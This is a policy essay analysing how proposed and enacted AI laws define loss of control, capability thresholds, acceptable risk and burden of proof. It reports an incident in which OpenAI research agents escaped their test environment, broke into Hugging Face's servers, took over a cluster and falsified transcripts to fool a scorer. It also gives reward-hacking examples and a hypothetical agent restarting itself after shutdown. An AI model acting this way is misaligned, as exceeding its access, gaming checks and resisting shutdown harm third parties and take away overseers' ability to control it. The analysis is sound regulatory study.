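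The outcome has increased support for a lower threshold, though SB 53's requirements have not changed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the incident would have come under SB 1047, his stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The emergency office responded that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a duty to disclose hacks by agents, and on 21 August OpenAI asked for stronger rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists reporting of serious safety incidents among the essential elements of a frontier AI law.

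### The incident under the AI Kill Switch Act

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the breach and an earlier dispute over Anthropic's models. But the draft that Lieu's office published is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach. The drafters probably did not have such a case in mind, and it is doubtful whether their text covers it.

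It is unclear whether the Act applies to a model that its developer has not released. A company is covered only if it offers "such technology" to third parties and earned $500 million from it the year before. This could mean that the Act covers only released systems, as Broadband Breakfast reads it, which would exclude OpenAI's research model.

The revenue rule makes more sense if a company qualifies through its AI business as a whole. If "such technology" means one particular model, a model launched this year escapes the Act however widely people use it, because it earned nothing last year. Congress can hardly want a shutdown power that does not apply to new models. Under the broader reading, OpenAI would be a covered company because of the models it sells, and its research model would be covered technology if it passed the Act's computing threshold, which does not depend on release.

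Even on the broader reading, the Act would not cover a laboratory that sold nothing and kept a very powerful system to itself. The Act also exempts entities that operate a covered system for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only", and a company might claim that its in-house research is non-commercial. The Secretary could narrow these gaps when updating the Act's definitions each year, and would have to consider the need to cover organisations that could advance AI capabilities in national security, including cybersecurity.

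The exclusion for testing is harder to fix by regulation. Roll Call reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would set rules on which security incidents the bill covers. But the bill's text lets the agency update only the definitions of entities and technology, so Congress would have to narrow the testing exclusion if it is too broad.

The Act requires red-teaming to take place "in a controlled environment". OpenAI intended its environment to be controlled, but it was not. A company could answer that "other structured testing" carries no such condition, and that the agents were still working on their test problems when they broke into Hugging Face. That reading would let a developer call almost anything an agent did afterwards a test, wherever it did it. The exclusion presumably exists so that companies can look for dangerous behaviour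 without risking a shutdown order each time they find some. That purpose does not require ignoring damage to other people's servers, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a test. The better reading is therefore that the exclusion ends where the authorised test environment ends. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says so.

The exclusion also works differently at different stages of the incident.

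| Event | Where it happened | Does the testing exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: agents reach the internet without permission | Training runs | Probably not, since training is not testing |
| 8 July: agents set up a new message board | OpenAI's internal service, during a hacking test | Probably |
| 11–12 July: agents break into Hugging Face | Another company's servers | Disputed; the better reading is no |
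| 13–19 July: agents take over a research cluster | OpenAI's own systems, outside the test machines | Unclear |

The events in May are perhaps the clearest examples of covered incidents, though they are easy to overlook because they did so little damage. The ordinary meaning of "structured testing" does not include training a model, although OpenAI could object that this sort of training resembles testing because it consists of graded tasks.

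If the exclusion does not apply, the loss-of-control clause fits the attack best. The agents entered systems they had no permission to use and got around OpenAI's restrictions on them. The falsified transcripts might also count as concealment if an automatic scorer is a "monitoring mechanism". The published accounts do not describe agents resisting a shutdown instruction or quantify the damage.

### When an ordinary fault counts

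A clause broad enough to cover the Hugging Face agents may also cover many ordinary software faults. OpenAI recalls an old experiment in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system finds an unintended way to score well. It still happens in the most capable models, mostly as simple shortcuts.

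Suppose a company measures its AI customer-service agent by the number of complaints it closes, and the agent starts closing complaints without resolving them. This is a loss-of-control scenario under the Act's definition because the agent is pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, even though a manager could correct it the same afternoon.

The Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, and any order must be proportionate to the incident, so the Act's defenders could reply that nobody would shut down a model over this. But rules under the Act would require companies to report every covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and violations could cost up to $2 million a day. Companies might send in thousands of trivial reports to be safe, or quietly adopt their own narrower definition. Either response would make it harder for officials to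 spot the reports that matter.

A court could narrow the clause by stressing the word "pursues", since giving a single wrong answer is not pursuing anything. That reading would exclude isolated slips, but not the customer-service agent, which does the same thing every day.

Reading "goal" narrowly creates a different problem. OpenAI wanted its agents to pass a test, and they were trying to pass it, so its lawyers could argue that the agents pursued the intended goal by forbidden means. The two accounts of the incident also differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues emphasise the effort to understand the scorer. Whether a company faces an order should not depend on which description of an agent's motives is more accurate.

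A list of prohibited acts would be better than the general phrase about goals. Three of the Act's four examples already describe acts: changing safety restrictions, subverting monitoring or shutdown, and gaining access to model weights, all without authorisation. A legislator could add entering computer systems without authorisation and make the list exhaustive. The definition would then cover the agents at Hugging Face but not the customer-service agent. The fourth example, disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context", could stay if the Act defined that term.

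### Acting only after the event

The main objection to any conduct criterion is that it lets an authority act only after something has gone wrong. "In national security, you don't wait for an attack," Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who wrote his state's first AI safety bill, told Mission Local. If the first serious loss of control is permanent, the power to act afterwards is useless. The proposed FRONTIER Act would avoid the problem by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN.

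Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could give emergency orders only after a covered incident had occurred, though some supporters describe the Act as allowing earlier action. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that it would empower the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The text mentions credible risk only in connection with what companies must be able to do. The Secretary must consider requiring them to have graduated measures ready, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its capabilities, for use when there is evidence that a covered incident may happen.

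How much the objection matters depends on which events count as incidents. Agents reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before they broke into Hugging Face. If the Act had been law and had covered the research model, and if the internal team's observations had been enough to make OpenAI "aware" of an incident, a report would have been due by about mid-June, some four weeks before the break-in. A rule with a harm floor would have given officials nothing to act on in June, and perhaps not in July. The objection is strongest against harm floors and weaker against clauses that treat an escape as an incident in itself. The objection still holds for a system that causes irreversible harm the first time it escapes.

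Unlike forecasts, conduct criteria rest on facts that people can check. Lieu wrote that the Commerce Department had "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options" when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June. With a list of incidents, a company at least knows what will expose it to an order, a court has a specific event to examine, and an official does not have to persuade anyone that a disaster is coming.

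Some of those facts are much easier to check than others. Hugging Face found the break-in on its own servers, so an official could have confirmed it without OpenAI's help. Only OpenAI had the evidence of what its agents had done in May. It asked outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept the right to redact non-public information from what the investigators published.

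The triggers that could work earliest therefore depend on records that only the company holds, while deaths and large losses are easier for outsiders to see but come late. A legislature that wants early triggers has to give officials access to those records. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony. But a subpoena is of little use until someone knows what to ask for, and in early July even the OpenAI leaders handling the first security incident did not know that the message board existed.

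## Criteria based on what a system can do

A *capability criterion* would let an authority act on what a system can do, without waiting for an incident. Alex Sobel, the MP who introduced the UK superintelligence bill, wrote in PoliticsHome that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "nobody will control it once it exists". He expects it to resist shutdown and copy itself.

A system's past good behaviour would be weak evidence that it is safe. If it has a goal that people would not let it pursue, it has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to succeed. A less capable system might try too soon and fail, which would warn its developer and give them a chance to retrain it. Rules based on conduct may therefore work best on the least dangerous systems.

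Two bills rely mainly on capability: the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Neither is law.

### The UK definition of superintelligence

ControlAI drafted the UK bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. A complete draft was online by May 2026. On 7 September, MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that the group had published the bill and that Sobel was due to present it the next day. The May draft may differ in places from the text Parliament received.

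Section 3 of ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can cause serious damage to UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities in their work. These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not require anyone to show that the system has misbehaved or is likely to.

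The UK draft's list leaves out the company that built the system. An AI that could permanently lock out its developer would not meet the draft's definition of superintelligence if the police could still stop it by raiding the data centre. The definition depends on the last line of defence, so a system could get past several earlier ones without meeting it. The EU Code's definition, by contrast, would treat locking out the developer as a loss of control.

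A system seems to need the ability to defeat only one of the four authorities, because the list just names the bodies that count. That is a low bar, since criminals with encrypted phones circumvent a police force every day. The definition's scope is therefore limited mainly by the requirement of serious damage to national security, which the draft does not define.

Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the defences it would face. An unchanged model could meet the definition one year but not the next if the government repaired its networks. The model's tools also matter, as does the number of copies, since 700 agents can attempt things that one cannot.

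Section 3 does not require the system to act on its own. A tool that simply obeyed a hostile government could qualify if it could disable British intelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* sets out a separate proposal, which Sobel supports, with a definition closer to loss of control. It covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The word "autonomously" would exclude the obedient tool. However, the "and" means a system would have to be capable of all three, and it is hard to imagine a test for whether a system can upend international stability.

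### The four precursor skills

Nobody can safely stage a contest between an AI and the British state to see who wins. The draft would therefore have the government track four "precursor skills", which suggest that a system is getting close:

- *Cybersecurity attack*: breaking into computer systems or networks.
- *Human manipulation*: persuading or deceiving people into acts that would foreseeably cause serious harm, or that would work against public safety, public health or national security. Persuading people to express opinions that human rights law protects does not count.
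- *Financial resource acquisition*: obtaining enough money or credit to pay for infrastructure, services or staff.
- *High-risk technology development*: designing, making or buying dangerous technology, such as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or robots that can injure people.

The Home Secretary would have to specify these four in regulations and could add others if Parliament approved.

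A system has one of these skills only if it has it "independently", a condition it can meet in three ways. The human's part may be a formality. The human may only supply resources or access, or carry out steps the system has chosen, as when an agent pays a courier to plug a device into an office computer. Or the human may have too little say over the important steps to be directing them. A model would not meet the condition if a professional hacker used it to write code faster and decided each move herself. An agent would meet it if someone gave it a target and left it to work alone, even if it did just what its user asked, because independence in this sense depends on who does the work, not on whether the system obeys.

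Some of the skills have a very low threshold. The definition of the financial skill sets no minimum amount, so an agent that earns enough from a small web shop to rent a server already seems to have that skill.

### When an improvement becomes a crime

The main offences concern improving precursor skills. A company would not commit an offence merely by owning a web-shop agent, but anyone who intentionally worked to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill would be facilitating the development of superintelligence. The maximum sentence would be life, the same as for building superintelligence. Good intentions would be no defence.

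Suppose a British security firm trains an agent to find weaknesses in hospital networks so that the hospitals can repair them. On a plain reading, the firm has committed the offence, even if the agent poses no threat to the state. ControlAI may well intend this, since a law meant to stop development short of superintelligence has to apply some way before that point. But a bill against superintelligence would then also govern a good deal of ordinary security research.

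An improvement is material if someone with relevant expertise in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase, given the evidence reasonably available at the time. Regulations could name particular tests or scores as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, so a developer could not escape the law by keeping a model just under a fixed score. But a company planning a training run could not know which expert a court would later believe.

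How much a system has improved is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A small model that goes from solving 2 hacking problems in 100 to solving 20 has improved much more than a leading model that goes from 95 to 96, but the leading model is far more dangerous. The draft's emergency power avoids this problem because it depends on the level of a skill. The Home Secretary could act once a skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security, whether or not the company had broken any rule.

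Improving one skill can also improve others. A model that gets better at programming will probably get better at hacking, even if its developer didn't intend it. The draft would require developers to manage abilities that are likely to carry over in this way. If their work nevertheless materially improved one of the four skills, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could produce a superintelligence. The court could convict the developer only if the developer had handled that risk unreasonably.

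### Automated AI research

A capability test measures what a model can do on the day of the test. If AI systems start to design their successors, the results could quickly go out of date. Both bills try to address this. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* reports that the US bill lists the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research among the precursors of superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Representative Casar told reporters it was critical for the bill to target recursive self-improvement.

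Under the heading "precursor accelerants", the UK draft would criminalise work meant to let AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

The definition of an independent skill disregards a human whose role is nominal, but the definition of material autonomy has no such clause. A laboratory could therefore hire someone to approve every stage of a research programme that nobody on the staff understood, and argue that it had complied with the law. The drafters could close this gap by adding the same clause to the definition of material autonomy.

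### The two limbs of the US ban

Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 23 September and Casar introduced the House bill a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some press accounts give an earlier date because reporters treated the bill's announcement as its introduction. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* described it as "introduced today" when the sponsors announced it on 3 September, but that same day the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called it "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

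The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of superintelligence between their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and their later press release of 23 September, which was reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that met either part of the definition would be illegal.

| | Summary at the announcement | Release at the introduction |
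|---|---|---|
| Human-level limb | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could do so after easy modification | Exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains |
| Disempowerment limb | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

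The later version is narrower overall. A system that only matched people no longer qualifies, and neither does one that could only "undermine" the government, which an effective propaganda campaign might do. The later version also omits the reference to easy modification, which matters for a model that has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it, because someone with a copy of the weights can often train the refusals away. However, both versions are the sponsors' summaries, and a court would apply the wording of the bill.

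The human-level criterion has little to do with control. A system could outperform people at most mental work and still stop whenever its operator told it to. It is also unclear whose ability sets the standard, and an average adult's is far below a leading specialist's. In comments reported by TRT Haber, Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a group that favours business-friendly AI laws, objected that some companies' executives could say they had already passed the threshold. He argued that the bill would then amount to a ban on AI.

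ControlAI praised the sponsors for defining superintelligence by its capacity to defeat the federal government, because Congress would not have to predict the technical details of how such a system would work. This is an advantage of the disempowerment limb, but officials would have to judge from tests of much smaller abilities whether a system could bring about something that has never happened.

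The Act would also cover some systems that fall well short of both limbs. Its new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands". The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Act's reach would depend heavily on what counts as a capability. Any agent with administrator rights on the server that runs it can block a shutdown, and a company could remove that ability by changing the agent's permissions.

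### Computing power as a filter

The US bill bases its pause on advanced AI on a much simpler measure, its threshold of 10^25 training operations. The Standard reported that under the House version, the new secretary would adjust that figure every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. After that, they would need federal approval to deploy such systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

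The number of operations used to train a system is a good way to decide whose systems to examine more closely. A company can estimate it before training begins, from the number of chips and the length of the run, and it doesn't require agreement on what human-level reasoning is. But it is not evidence that a particular system is dangerous or hard to control, since a model above the threshold might only translate text and reliably follow instructions.

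Under the EU AI Act, which is law, a general-purpose model above the same figure, 10^25 operations, is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it does not. During the US pause, the count alone would be enough to stop work. The sponsors could defend this as a stopgap until there is a regulator that can run proper tests. But the pause could also hinder efforts to keep control of a model. If a company discovered during the pause that a covered model had begun to interfere with shutdown commands, retraining the model would count as a modification, so the company would need an exception to do it.

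The UK draft identifies which developers to monitor by their use of computing power. It would let the government require major suppliers of AI computing power to record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose.

### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies also set their own capability thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs but lets each developer choose the levels. The highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy, is Critical. In September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. It then released the model but limited who could use its full hacking abilities.

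The same finding would therefore have very different consequences depending on whether a company or a government acted on it. OpenAI treated a Critical rating as a reason to add safeguards. Under the UK draft, a comparable finding could justify an emergency direction to stop using the system, and a company that had deliberately improved the skill might face prosecution.

OpenAI's approach has some merit, because a dangerous ability is less of a threat behind good safeguards than without them. But the company judges its own safeguards. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said that the Sanders-Casar bill overlooks other ways to prevent harm, and pointed to existing proposals for independent bodies to verify companies' safety practices, according to TRT Haber. Such a body could check safeguards as well as capabilities.

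### A strong system that obeys and a weak one that resists

Two hypothetical systems show how much the choice of criterion matters. The first is an expert hacking model that could cripple police and military networks. In every test and real task, it has done only what its authorised operators asked and has stopped when told to. The second is a mediocre agent that schedules warehouse deliveries. It cannot break into anything, but it has twice used its routine maintenance permissions to restart itself after its operator shut it down, and staff finally unplugged the server.

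| Text | Status | Does it apply to the hacking model? | Does it apply to the warehouse agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK superintelligence bill | Proposal | Yes, if the model could seriously damage national security | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposal | Yes, if it could disempower humanity; otherwise perhaps as a dangerous capability | Perhaps, if it counts as a frontier system |
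| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | Not until an incident occurs | Yes, if the company and the system are large enough |
| SB 53 | Law | The developer must manage and disclose the risk, but no official can halt the model | No, because nobody was hurt and the risk of catastrophe is tiny |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, as a cyberattack risk, but not as a loss of control | On the literal definition, yes, although the Code limits systemic risks to large-scale ones |
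| OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold | Company policy | Yes | No |

Most of the capability texts apply to the system its operators can control and miss the one they could not. The chance that control fails is the chance that a system resists control multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it does. Capability mainly affects the second of these, which helps explain why the texts miss that system.

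For the warehouse agent, the first number is close to one and the second is close to zero. For the hacking model, the second might be 90%, but careful people could put the first anywhere from one in ten to one in a million. The chance of losing control would then be between 9% and about one in a million. Finding that the model is highly capable barely narrows that range.

The second number also depends on the overseers, who can isolate a system, monitor it and limit its permissions. The UK draft gives developers little credit for such measures. Following a voluntary safety code would be no defence, and a court deciding whether a developer was reckless could disregard precautions that only manage the dangers of a superintelligence instead of preventing its development. Those precautions could still reduce the sentence. This is consistent with Sobel's view that nobody could control such a system.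 If he is wrong about some of the systems the definition covers, the law would treat careful and careless developers of those systems much the same.

Defenders of capability criteria can reply that nobody knows how to measure how likely a model is to try to evade human control. OpenAI and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' own messages, yet they gave different accounts of what the agents were trying to do. An official would have even less evidence about a model that had not yet acted. Other laws avoid this problem by restricting dangerous things regardless of what their owners intend, and Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can weigh plutonium, while tests of AI capability are subject to error. Skill at finding software flaws also has far more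 everyday uses than plutonium does.

The reply is convincing for a system near the line in section 3 of the UK draft, where a single mistake about the system's motives could leave no chance to correct it. It is much less convincing for a web-shop agent. It also does not justify ignoring behaviour, since people can see that the warehouse agent restarted itself after a shutdown without a theory of its intentions. The UK draft takes some account of such evidence, because a court would have to consider whether a developer had failed to act on warnings or test results. But that would matter only if the developer's work carried a substantial risk of producing a superintelligence, and work on a delivery scheduler almost certainly carries no such risk.

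## How much risk is unacceptable, and who must prove it

Suppose two officials agree that a powerful hacking model has a 1% chance of escaping its operators' control this year, and agree on an estimate of the damage that would follow. They could still disagree about whether to restrict it. One might think the chance is worth taking for a tool that could help secure thousands of hospitals, while the other thinks nobody should impose that chance on people who never agreed to it. More testing would not settle the argument, because they disagree about how much each loss matters and who should have to bear it. Calling a risk "unacceptable" therefore involves both a forecast, which experts can improve, and a value judgement, on which they have no special authority.

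Legislators can decide how much risk is unacceptable by writing a level of risk into the law. If they write only "unacceptable", they leave that decision to whoever applies the law first.

### Ways to set the level

The simplest approach is a fixed limit on the probability of a harm, or on the expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. US rules for commercial space launches limit expected public casualties to one per 10,000 launches. Engineers can estimate that number from failure rates, debris models and the record of earlier launches. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping control, so a developer facing such a limit could choose assumptions that put its model just below it, and an official would have no good way to check them.

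A fixed limit also has to specify whether it applies to each model or to all models combined. If ten companies each run a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster per year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% a year and almost 10% over a decade. A regulator that assessed each model separately could approve all ten, even if it would have rejected their combined risk.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks, uses a more flexible approach called tolerability. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested these boundaries for one person's chance of being killed in a year:

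| Yearly chance of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between that ceiling and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the company has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The figures are guidance, but companies have a legal duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. A company in the middle band must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

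HSE also proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at an industrial site as intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 uses a similar number of casualties in its definition of catastrophic risk, but requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Evan Hubinger estimates a chance above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade, or more than 1% a year. That is over 50 times HSE's limit, for a far worse accident. His estimate covers AI as a whole rather than a single site, and many people reject it. But even if it were 50 times too high, the risk would still be at about HSE's limit.

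Tolerability suits AI fairly well in the middle band because officials don't need a precise probability there. They can find out whether a developer could afford a better monitoring system more easily than they can estimate the chance that its model escapes. But they still need a number to apply the ceiling, and the systems that worry people most are the ones that might be above it.

Another approach is to compare the risk with something else, such as the system's benefits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is still a bill, would require enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". This standard sets no upper limit on the risk. A hypothetical model expected to bring $500 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 10% chance of causing $4 trillion in damage. The benefits might go mainly to the company and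 its customers, while everyone else shares the risk. The bill would apply this test when licensed outside organisations assess the largest developers. Its emergency power uses a different test that does not mention benefits.

A regulator could instead ask whether a new model is riskier than models already in use. That makes sense for some kinds of misuse, since a model adds little danger by repeating what anyone can find in a library. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second system that nobody can stop is an additional danger even if one already exists. Small increases can also compound. If each new model were allowed to be 20% riskier than the last one approved, the tenth could be about six times as risky as the original baseline.

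### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to set their own criteria for accepting systemic risks. For loss of control, they must define measurable "risk tiers" based on what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what would count as more dangerous.

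The signatory must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability, the model improves later or its safeguards work less well than expected. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. It must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, and assess the risk again.

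The Code requires companies to set a risk limit but doesn't say what it should be. Two companies could set very different limits and both comply, as long as each could justify its own. This flexibility is reasonable while the science is immature, and the Commission can at least question a weak justification. But the company that profits from a release makes the first judgement about how much risk other people should bear.

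### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Decision theory offers a way to connect the level of risk to the consequences of getting it wrong. An official can make two mistakes: restricting a system that would have been safe, or failing to restrict one that goes on to cause harm. Call the cost of restricting wrongly C1. Call the avoidable loss from wrongly leaving the system alone C2. If *p* is the probability that the system will cause the loss, restricting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1 and not restricting has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Restricting is the cheaper choice when

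*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

The figures in this table are invented:

| Cost of restricting wrongly (C1) | Avoidable loss (C2) | Restrict if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $100 billion | About 2% |
| $2 billion | $10 billion | About 17% |
| $100 million | $100 billion | About 0.1% |

C2 is only the loss that the restriction would prevent, minus the cost of the restriction itself. Suppose an escaped model would do $100 billion of damage, but a foreign company is about to release a similar one, so a restriction at home would save only $10 billion. The threshold then rises from 2% to 17%. British ministers made a similar argument when they objected that blocking a model at home would not stop others abroad. This is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence, but not proof that a restriction would be pointless.

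The last row might describe a pause of two weeks. A short pause is less burdensome than a permanent ban, so it can be justified at a much lower probability of disaster. However, a pause may only postpone the disaster unless somebody uses the time to investigate or fix the problem. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" but requires a full written finding for a final one.

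None of these thresholds is close to 50%. Waiting until a disaster is more likely than not would make sense only if a mistaken restriction did as much damage as the disaster.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule stops being useful when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose an official values each human life at $10 million and sets the cost of a mistaken restriction at $2 billion. The death of all eight billion people would then count as a loss of $80 quadrillion, and the official should restrict any system with more than a one-in-40-million chance of causing it. Nobody can show that a frontier model's risk is below that level. If the official treats extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies restriction, and the rule no longer separates dangerous systems from safe ones.

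The formula also treats the decision as final. In practice an official can lift a restriction later, but cannot recover a permitted system after an irreversible escape. This is a reason to restrict at a lower probability than the formula gives, especially if researchers are likely to learn something useful during the delay. But restrictions can do irreversible harm too, for example to patients who die before a delayed model helps to find a treatment.

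The most common difficulty is that nobody knows *p*. For the obedient hacking model in the previous section, careful people could put the chance of losing control anywhere from about one in a million to 9%, a range that includes a threshold of 2%. Averaging the two extremes doesn't settle whether to restrict the model, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average is about 4.5%, which is above the threshold, but the geometric average, which suits quantities that differ by many multiples, is 0.03%, well below it.

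The rule still shows which disagreements matter. If the threshold is 2% and even the most worried experts put the probability at one in 10,000, the experts don't need to agree on the exact figure. If their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the result depends on what the law requires an official to do when in doubt.

### Precaution

At the 1992 UN summit in Rio, governments declared that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The declaration is not binding and does not concern AI. Its version of the precautionary principle is fairly modest, because it rejects only one reason for inaction. A stronger version would forbid an activity until someone had shown it was safe.

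The case for precaution is unusually strong for loss of control. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but they could not do so after one that permanently removed people's ability to respond. A developer also has a reason to interpret uncertain evidence optimistically, because it gains most of the profit from a release but would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the AI policy blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to treating AI like an ordinary workplace hazard. He argues that people can weigh harms against benefits when a mistake injures some workers, but that frontier AI could involve mistakes nobody can undo.

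The best-known objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that restrictions create risks of their own, so a principle that forbids every risky action would also forbid the restrictions. For example, withholding a model that can hack might leave hospitals with security flaws that criminals find first. A rule that stopped only careful companies could also let careless ones take the lead. And an official who didn't need firm evidence could cite a possible catastrophe to punish a company the government disliked.

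Sunstein nevertheless supports precautions against some catastrophic or irreversible harms, even when nobody can assign a probability to them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence to require before taking precautions. A story about how a model might escape should not be enough, because someone could tell a similar story about every frontier model. Evidence about the particular system, such as a failed shutdown, is a much better reason. The warehouse agent's restarting itself would count as such evidence, but the agent could do so little damage that its operator could probably deal with it alone.

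### Who has to prove it

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the *standard of proof* is how sure the decision-maker must be. With estimates as far apart as those for the hacking model, the burden of proof could decide the case. The developer cannot release the model if it has to show that the model is safe, but it can if the government has to show that the model is dangerous.

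California came close to putting the burden of proof on developers. Under SB 1047 as it stood in March 2024, a developer would have had to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). To make one, the developer would have needed to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, while allowing a safety margin and considering what others could do by modifying the model later. It would then have certified its conclusion to a state agency under penalty of perjury.

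A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it had strong security, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not train or release the model while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. An honest mistake was not a violation if the developer reported it within 30 days and stopped operating the model until the developer complied. The state would have had to go to court to enforce these rules, and the strongest remedies, such as a shutdown, required actual harm or an imminent threat.

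It is very hard to rule out a dangerous ability in a leading model, because failing to find one does not show that it is absent. The determination would probably have exempted weaker models, while developers of the strongest ones would have argued about what "unreasonable" meant. Legislators later removed the determination from the bill, which the governor then vetoed.

Proposals can also assign the burden of proof implicitly. OpenAI has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the centre could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. A delay caused by understaffing would therefore have the same effect as a favourable evaluation. The proposal also relies on the term "severe risk" without defining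 it.

| Text | Status | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 version | Never became law | The developer, that it can reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities | The extra duties apply |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer, that the risk is acceptable by its own criteria | The developer should not proceed |
| OpenAI's proposal | Company proposal | A government centre evaluates the model but cannot block it | The developer may release |
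| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The Commerce Secretary, that "adequate evidence" supports an order | The order should end |
| Anthropic's draft | Company proposal | The Commerce Department, that the risk is imminent | The model stays available |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | The Homeland Security Secretary, that a covered incident has happened | No order |

The usual reason for putting the burden of proof on a company is that it knows its product best. In criminal cases under British safety law, an employer that claims it did everything reasonably practicable has to prove it. The argument applies strongly to AI, because the developer holds the test results and the agents' logs. But a developer that had to prove safety to a hostile official might never succeed, however careful it was.

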